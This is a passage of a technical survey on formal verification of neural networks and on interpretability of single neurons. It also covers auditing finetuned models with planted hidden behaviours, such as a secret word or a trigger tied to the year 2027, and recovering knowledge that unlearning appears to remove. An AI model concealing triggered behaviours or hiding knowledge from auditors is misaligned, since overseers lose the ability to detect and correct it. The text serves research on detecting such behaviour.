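Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which could be replaced by 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to strong turns left or right, and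 the system issues the one with the lowest score. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a wrong advisory for inputs between the tested points.

Six of the ten specifications show the range of results:

| Specification | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
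| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 hours |

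The last result exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, and there had been signs of it in simulations too. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The developers decided that this was acceptable, so the fault lay in the specification. Even a valid proof that the networks met that specification would have shown little about their safety.

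Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs. For one of them, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 altered the advisory, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. Larger regions leave more neurons undecided. None of these proofs shows that aircraft following the advisories will stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that to future work.

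### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Most leading verifiers now put off splitting even longer. They enclose each undecided ReLU neuron between two straight lines and carry the resulting linear bounds through the network. If a neuron's pre-activation u lies between l, which is negative, and r, which is positive, then

α·u ≤ max(0, u) ≤ r·(u − l) / (r − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the box where interval arithmetic failed, l is −0.15 and r is 0.15 for h₁, so h₁ is at most 0.5·u + 0.075. Substituting this into the formula for y gives

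y ≤ 0.5 + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.15 − (x₁ − x₂) = 2·x₂ − 0.35

Since x₂ is at most 0.15, y is at most −0.05, and the proof needs no cases at all.

This is the idea behind CROWN, the first of a family of methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the family. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradients to find the slopes that give the tightest bounds. In the sensor example, α = 0 gives a lower bound of −0.5 on y, which is exact, while α = 1 gives −0.65.

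Relaxation still loses information. If x₁ ranges from 0.7 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.15, the relaxation bounds h₁ above by (u + 0.3)/3. This gives an upper bound of 0.05 on y, although the true maximum is −0.05. The verifier then has to branch. It can treat the two states of h₁ separately, which gives a maximum of −0.05 in each. Alternatively, it can split the box at x₁ = 0.85. In the left half, h₁ is always zero and y is at most −0.05. The right half is the box from the previous calculation.

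Branch-and-bound repeats this process, calculating bounds, discarding the parts already proved, and splitting the rest again. β-CROWN includes the conditions from each split when it calculates the bounds, and all the methods in its family run on graphics processors, which handle many parts in parallel. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between complete verifiers, which need branch-and-bound and take exponential time in the worst case, and verifiers that use only a relaxation, which can run in polynomial time but will leave some true specifications unproved.

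### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams took part and the regular track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 3,373 problems from 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

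The ACAS Xu problems have become easy. Three tools decided all 186 of them within a limit of 116 seconds each, including those on which Reluplex had given no answer. Results elsewhere were more mixed:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs covered | Problems | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of distances, angles and speeds | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | regions around encoded sentences | 1,080 | 100% |
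| VGG-16 | 138 million | photographs with one to all pixels changed | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes to small photographs | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | small changes to pictures of road signs | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | 200 | 61.5% |

The overall share falls from 94% to 91% without safeNLP, which supplies almost a third of the problems. Neither figure is an estimate of how much of a typical network's behaviour is provable, because the organisers of each set choose its difficulty. The vision transformer set, for instance, excludes both images that a basic CROWN-like method can easily verify and images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample. On the traffic sign set, all 36 of the winner's answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any specification.

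The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN decided every problem for a network with 138 million parameters but failed to decide 77 of the 200 for transformers about two thousand times smaller. When only a few pixels can change, most ReLU neurons can stay either active or inactive throughout, however large the network is. Transformers multiply activations together and use smooth functions that are harder than ReLU to enclose between straight lines. The transformers tested have two or three layers, compared with 64 in Qwen3.8-27B.

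The competition also exposes errors in eight of the 13 verifiers, each of which gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN made one such error, and a tool with a bug in its output made 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its makers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

Competition organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a claim that a specification holds is harder to check. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 vision transformer specifications hold. It received full marks on this set because no other tool's results contradicted it, although it came tenth overall and had ten incorrect results on other sets. The competition results don't show whether ACT made a breakthrough or gave an unsound answer. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to produce proofs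 that a separate program can check.

### Why verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that violates a specification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof converts a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all the clauses. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron can evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

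clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the results for n clauses, which can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. Additional neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for deciding whether the output can reach n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a bound on a single output is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer, so depth isn't the source of the difficulty. (The "co" is there because the task is to show that no counterexample exists.) The number of inputs matters more. With two inputs, each neuron in a single hidden layer defines a line across the input plane, and 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions. The network is linear in each region, so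 a verifier can check them one by one. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use this geometry to show that verification time for shallow networks is polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else stays fixed. Checking every region is infeasible when the input is a photograph with 150,528 values.

Enumerating the regions of a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and n hidden neurons takes time of roughly n to the power (ℓ − 1)·d. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), Froese, Grillo and colleagues showed that this is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT requires exponential time, is true. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).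 Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The optimality claim depended on the hypothesis, so it is no longer supported, and a substantially faster method may exist.

The NP-completeness result still stands because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Froese and colleagues also have results of another kind, called W-hardness, which don't depend on it either and suggest that having few inputs doesn't by itself make verification easy. All these results concern the worst case, so verifiers could cut the solving time for some ACAS Xu problems from days to seconds without contradicting them.

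### Real numbers and deployed networks

The proofs for the sensor network assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually round after every operation. Calculated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order also matters, because subtracting 2²⁴ before adding 1 gives 1 in both. A deployed network may add its products in a different order on different hardware or from one run to the next.

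Rounding can undermine a proof either in the verifier's own arithmetic or in the deployed network. The verifier Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact ones were too slow. It regularly measured the accumulated error and restored its equations when the error passed a limit, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Even if a proof about the ideal network is flawless, rounding may make the deployed network's outputs differ from the ideal network's.

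Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on networks designed to behave differently depending on numerical precision or the order of operations. None of the verifiers was sound for the deployed networks, including those that correctly bound the ideal output. The result matters most when the developer may be dishonest, because an ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism. In the sensor example, a margin of −0.05 is far larger than any rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, but for outputs very close to the threshold, rounding can change the answer even if nobody intended it.

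A verifier can follow the deployed system's exact precision and order of operations only if that system always computes in the same way. Rounding errors are easier to bound in networks that use limited-precision integers, but verification isn't necessarily easier. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification concerns individual bits. The class PSPACE includes all problems in NP and probably harder ones. A proof about a full-precision model doesn't automatically carry over to its quantized copy.

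### Proofs about small changes

Most specifications in VNN-COMP cover small regions around particular examples. In MetaRoom, a set of problems about cameras on indoor robots, some proofs cover a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, and each image requires a separate proof.

Local robustness doesn't require the original answer to be right, either. In the sensor network, let x₁ lie between 0.95 and 1 and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. The two readings always differ by at least 0.5, so the right answer is "disagree". But h₁ and h₂ are active throughout, and y = x₁ + 3·x₂ − 1.5 is never below 0.5, so the network provably gives the same wrong answer for every input in this region.

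Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this lowers their accuracy somewhat. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that correctly classifies 83.5% of the small colour photographs in its test set. For 66.0% of the test images, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the classification is correct and stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

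Some proofs cover every state of a system within fixed limits. The cersyve problems test whether a network correctly certifies the safety of a controller with two to six state variables everywhere within such limits. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving the certification correct in six and incorrect in the other six. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and each problem also includes the dynamics of the controlled system.

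### Properties without a formula

The sensor task and collision avoidance have specifications because someone can write the desired behaviour in terms of measured quantities. Ordinary software often has them too. For example, a memory error has an exact definition whatever the program is for. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system once took 20 person-years, so AI has made this kind of proof much less work.

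Nobody can write "harmless" as a formula over a language model's activations or output scores, and reducing the computation that proofs require does not solve this problem. The same instructions for handling a chemical may protect one reader and help another hurt someone, depending on circumstances outside the network. A verifier could prove that a model never gives a particular token the highest score over some region of inputs, but ruling out particular tokens is a poor substitute for proving that the model is harmless.

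When no formula defines the property to be proved, a second network can be used to check the first. The VNN-COMP problem set cGAN does this for a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. The second network estimates the vehicle's distance in each picture, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. A proof then establishes that the two networks agree, but if the second network estimates the distance wrongly for some pictures, a picture can satisfy the specification even though the vehicle may be at the wrong distance.

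The safeNLP problems come closer to harmful language. They use a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, which are the inputs to two small trained classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. Each box is the smallest one that contains the points for several rewordings of a relevant sentence. The verifier has to show that the classifier gives the intended label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

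A counterexample in one of these boxes may not correspond to any actual sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside a box that passed. The proofs also cover only the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, and not the much larger model that converts the sentences into numbers or any chatbot the classifier might protect.

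## What a single neuron's activation means

No formula defines "harmful", but a language model may compute an approximation of harmfulness while producing its answer. If one neuron activated on harmful requests and on nothing else, an analyst could monitor that neuron instead of specifying what counts as harmful. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether single neurons can be interpreted this way, and the debate intensified again in October 2026.

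### Firing, effect and name

The statement "this neuron detects X" combines what makes the neuron fire, what its activation does later in the network, and what a person chooses to call it. The sensor network is small enough for us to separate them. Neuron h₁ fires when the two readings add up to more than 1. It then raises y by twice its activation, which pushes the answer towards "agree". A person would still have to choose a name for the neuron.

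An analyst would probably name h₁ by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Whenever h₁ exceeds 0.8, both readings are above 0.8 and differ by less than 0.2, so "both sensors read high and agree" fits all of those inputs. But h₁ fires on half of all possible inputs, and in a quarter of those the readings differ by 0.5 or more. One of them is (1, 0.4), where the network wrongly outputs "agree". The name would hide this fault, because a neuron that detected agreement should push the output towards "agree".

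Changing a neuron's activation shows what the neuron does, but only for the inputs tried. Setting h₁ to zero leaves the answer unchanged on (1, 1), but on (1, 0.4) it lowers y from 0.7 to −0.1 and makes the answer correct. Someone who ran only the first experiment might conclude that h₁ hardly matters.

A neuron can be said to detect a concept if it activates when the concept is present, doesn't activate when the concept is absent, and has an effect that makes sense for that concept. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues test how well a neuron matches a concept by training a classifier to predict from that neuron's activation alone whether the concept is present in the text.

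### How the usual evidence misleads

Researchers usually name a neuron by looking for what its top-activating examples have in common. These are the texts or images, out of a large collection, on which the neuron is most active. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, describes a language-model neuron for the Titanic. It activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated functions, but a closer look showed that it often fired where the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it examined only the text before that point.

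An activation can also be caused by text far from the token where it occurs. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that depend on properties of the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The words on which that neuron fires could easily look random to someone who saw them without their context.

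For image networks, researchers also synthesise pictures by starting from noise and changing the pixels by gradient ascent to make the neuron as active as possible. The result depends on which local maximum the search reaches. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of Cammarata's essay, explains that one well-known network had seen far more dogs than cars in training, so the search tended to produce dog-like pictures even for neurons with no special connection to dogs.

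Automated descriptions save labour because a language model reads the top-activating passages and writes the label. Any bias in those passages carries over to the label.

Interventions test cause and effect, but an unnaturally strong push can produce an effect that the neuron never has in normal use. The website *Neuron Persona Library* records Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and down. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, the reply described the model as a smallpox virus. Of all 884,736 replies, 34,220 (about 4%) described the model as something other than an AI.

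The experiment does not justify calling that neuron a smallpox detector. The strongest push added a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream, whereas in normal use the neuron acts alongside 12,287 others in its layer. The experiment used one prompt, and under strong pushes about a third of the replies changed when only the batch (the set of inputs processed together) changed. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in reruns.

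All these methods need a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It cites work in which interpretability methods, including causal ones, gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. A plausible explanation of a trained neuron is therefore weak evidence unless the same method fails to produce one for an untrained network.

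### Cat faces and car fronts

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and other researchers spent years studying what its neurons do, and published an overview, *Zoom In*, in 2020. Many neurons in the early layers had understandable roles, such as detecting curves at particular angles. Neurons in later layers were harder to interpret. A well-known example, neuron 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated.

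*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. In the last layer, almost no neuron was easy to interpret. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls polysemantic neurons a roadblock for this line of work, which had tried to explain the network neuron by neuron.

Individual neurons in language models also looked hard to interpret. Ryzhenkov and Volkov repeat Anthropic's example of a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That same year, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

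### Three concepts in two neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied an explanation for such mixtures. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest useful case has three concepts, A, B and C, and two neurons with activations n₁ and n₂. Each concept adds its own pair of activations, and the three pairs point 120 degrees apart:

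A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.866)

C = (−0.5, −0.866)

To read a concept back, the next layer multiplies n₁ and n₂ by the two numbers in that concept's pair, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), so reading back A gives 1·1 + 0·0 = 1, and reading back B gives −0.5·1 + 0.866·0 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

| Concepts present | n₁, n₂ | A, B, C before ReLU | A, B, C after ReLU |
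|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.866 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.866 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept is recovered perfectly when it is present alone and at half strength when one other is present. When all three are present, they cancel out. The first neuron is polysemantic because its activation changes with each concept.

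Whether this arrangement pays depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose each is present on a share p of inputs, independently of the others. A network that gave A and B a neuron each and ignored C would be wrong whenever C was present, on a share p of inputs. The overlapping arrangement misreads something whenever at least two concepts are present, which happens on a share

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

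For p = 0.01, this is about one input in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for the network that ignores C. The two shares are equal at p = 0.5, and for more common concepts the network does better by ignoring C. The calculation does not depend on what the concepts mean, so cat faces and car fronts would be well suited to sharing a neuron simply because they rarely appear in the same picture.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If one concept adds (0.707, 0.707) to the activations of two neurons and another adds (0.707, −0.707), both neurons respond to both concepts. But the two directions are at right angles, so each concept can be recovered exactly, even when both are present. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. The cat-and-car neuron was therefore evidence that a single neuron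 is a poor unit of analysis, but weaker evidence that the network had too few neurons to give each concept its own orthogonal direction.

Many researchers accepted the superposition account anyway and stopped studying single neurons. They trained additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the overlapping directions.

### InceptionV1 revisited

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata rejects the conclusion he had helped establish. His team re-examined neuron 4e:55 using image synthesis guided by the activations that real photographs produce, and also studied what lowers its value. According to 雷峰网, they concluded that the neuron responds to V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the spray of a fireboat raise its value, while balls, wheels and round faces lower it. The supposed dog neurons turned out to respond to objects that face the camera symmetrically,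 and their output feeds into both the car and dog classifications.

In the superposition account, a later neuron must combine the dog neurons to recover the car feature, as the next layer recovers A, B and C above. Cammarata found no neuron that does this and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the required structure.

He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in the late layers to the architecture. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the last layer of the retrained network, 99–100% of neurons were easy to interpret. This counts against the idea that the original neurons were hard to interpret because the network was too small. However, the retrained model is a different network, so this result doesn't make the original's neurons easier to interpret, and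 a tester usually has to take a model's architecture as given.

To explain neurons in the original design, Cammarata retrained it and followed the least readable ones through training. They began with one function and then took on related ones, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw this neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

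This explanation is weak because a chain of reasonable steps can connect almost anything. In an example from 雷峰网, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli. An alarm attached to that neuron would go off for broccoli whether or not the steps leading there made sense. "V shape" is a better explanation because tests could show it to be wrong. It implies that untried V-shaped objects will raise the neuron's value and that round ones will lower it.

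The essay also covers current language models, whose gated neurons can have positive or negative activations. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and assesses it separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. Counting by pole also raises the share with one main job, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one job each. The researchers of 2020 might have called such a neuron polysemantic.

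*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the best models' internals at less than 0.01% and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's objection could hold even if every neuron had a clear label, since labels for individual neurons don't explain how the neurons work together. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarised the essay approvingly but called its most optimistic version highly speculative. Cammarata himself presents it as a working hypothesis.

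### What a neuron adds

Descriptions based on what makes a neuron fire leave out its effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, starts from that effect. It uses a tool called the J-lens to translate a neuron's fixed output vector into words that the model might go on to produce.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the Gospel of John. Its automated description doesn't mention this word. The neuron promotes "John" through negative activations, which reverse the output vector it adds to the residual stream. An analyst who collected only its highest positive activations would have missed this effect.

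Shone and Dunlap use this approach to answer three objections to studying neurons:

- Neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A neuron that served two unrelated concepts through one fixed vector would have to add both at once and leave other neurons to cancel the wrong one. This happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- Representations seem to change from layer to layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
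- Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. This proved true, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on this post and its companion, gives figures for the last point. For 15 of 18 facts, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model forget. When they interfered with the neurons that helped it recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. The remaining neurons apparently still supplied the information that the answer was a writer from that region.

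The 1% figure is evidence against superposition in the neurons' outputs, but it depends on the J-lens. The J-lens translates output vectors into words, so it may miss any part that matters only to later computation and doesn't correspond to a word. The figure also doesn't mean that the neurons respond to only one kind of input. For example, a monitor that used the John neuron to detect hacking would wrongly flag Bible study.

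### Detecting, steering and auditing

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their top-activating passages, descriptions and J-lens translations, without any labelled training data. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice when a developer has labelled examples of a harm, but neurons offer a start when nobody has collected any.

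The first case study compares each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original model. The audit reported by 新智元 used 68 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. Fifty-eight gave the model a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word that it hints at but never says, and the other ten were clean. Three versions of Claude Opus 5.5, each with different tools, investigated without knowing how the models had been trained. Each version made three attempts on each of the 58 models with a hidden behaviour.

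| What the auditor could use | Correct, out of 174 audits |
|---|---|
| outputs only | 40% |
| outputs, and pushing the model along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| all of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

One model would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. No prompt in the audit mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it on all three attempts.

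Neuron readings account for 14 of the 35 percentage points between the weakest and the strongest auditor, and the other internal tool accounts for the rest. These percentages exclude false alarms on the ten clean models. Another Claude Opus 5.5, which had access to the training descriptions, did the grading. The method also needs a version of the model from before the behaviour arose, which an auditor has if the behaviour came from finetuning but not if it developed during the model's original training.

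The other case study examines unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The test was WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. After unlearning, some models scored close to 25% when asked to choose A, B, C or D, about the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

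A tester with access to output probabilities could have found this without looking at a single neuron. The internal analysis adds an explanation. 新智元 describes two mechanisms:

- In the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test, text about cybersecurity acts like the trigger of a backdoor and disrupts the model's computation.
- In four others (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the answer seems to form in the middle layers and is blocked near the output. Neurons that were already active on all text become 3 to 50 times more active, and under TAR up to hundreds of times.

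Interventions support the view that the knowledge is still there. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, resetting a few dozen to their earlier behaviour brought some correct answers back to first place. For two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed one direction along which unlearning had shifted the model's internal signals. The share of questions with the correct answer in first place rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. These results agree with a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger that did not require analysing the models' internals. They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, and accuracy on other facts that could not be deduced from those returned to 88% of its original level.

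A recovered answer proves that the model still held the knowledge, but a failure to recover one is less conclusive. In the nine models where most correct answers no longer ranked first, the knowledge may be gone, or a different intervention might bring it back.

### What "interpretable" meant

Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses among alternative MLPs called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts for every token, the model's loss in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

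They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined and test it. A judge model given a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off in the range where it is strongly active, substituting activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This last result is the strongest evidence for the descriptions, because a description that only fitted existing examples would be a poor guide to writing new ones.

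A judge can be 95% accurate against random text and still be wrong in most of its positive predictions. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires, but also 4,995 on which it doesn't. Fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right. Random text is also an easy comparison. A description such as "Colorado" would score well even if the neuron fired only on Colorado's sports teams.

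The studies measured quite different things, so their percentages do not form a series in which neurons became steadily more readable:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| human rating, 0 to 14 | Anthropic's one-layer model, 2023 | median 0 |
| interpretable by the most generous automated measure | OpenAI's 2023 project | about 1.7% of neurons |
| "easily interpretable" | retrained InceptionV1, last layer | 99–100% of neurons |
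| one main job | Qwen3-32B | about 90% of poles |
| description distinguishes activating passages from random text | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 95% accuracy |
| output adds two unrelated concepts at once | models studied by Shone and Dunlap | 1% of cases or fewer |

The choice of test text matters as much as the choice of measure. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the descriptions tested on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, and wants them to predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Both demands are reasonable for safety work, where the inputs of most interest are unusual. A loss that rises by 2.9% on average could rise far more on a few rare texts.

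In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises in the three other families of dense models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons, but explaining a single token involves more neurons. For the model that Goodfire tested, the share is 12% instead of 7.8% when the count includes an expert that is always active.

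inneratom-ai also found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models look selective largely because the router sends them similar tokens. The group has not yet checked this on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token. It plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

### Where the predictions differ

Sparsity doesn't show which of the two accounts is correct. In the worked case, the activations are −0.5 and 0.866 when only concept B is present. Setting the weaker one to zero still leaves a readout of 0.75 for B and zero for A and C. Superposition can therefore survive the removal of weak activations quite well. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. This makes neurons more practical to work with, but it doesn't settle which account is correct.

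Retraining a network with fewer neurons is a better test of superposition. If the network uses superposition, it should pack unrelated rare concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata instead expects each neuron to cover a broader category. He cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. 雷峰网 reports that all ten neurons were readable, and that a single neuron for curves and rings had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

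This favours Cammarata, although curves are so common in photographs that superposition would offer little benefit for them. His results for rarer things are stronger evidence. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for them. An equivalent experiment on a large language model would be even more informative, because such a model deals with far more rare concepts than an image classifier does.

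The two accounts may also apply to different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression of this kind in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the resulting errors is probably not worthwhile, and that the residual stream needs compression much more.

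The dimensions of Qwen3.8-27B illustrate her last argument. Each layer has 17,408 MLP neurons, which all add their output vectors to a residual stream with 5,120 entries. In 5,120 dimensions, at most 5,120 vectors can all be at right angles to one another, so the outputs of even one layer must overlap, and the model has 64 layers. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, an analyst reading the residual stream would still have to separate overlapping directions.

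## Reading many activations together

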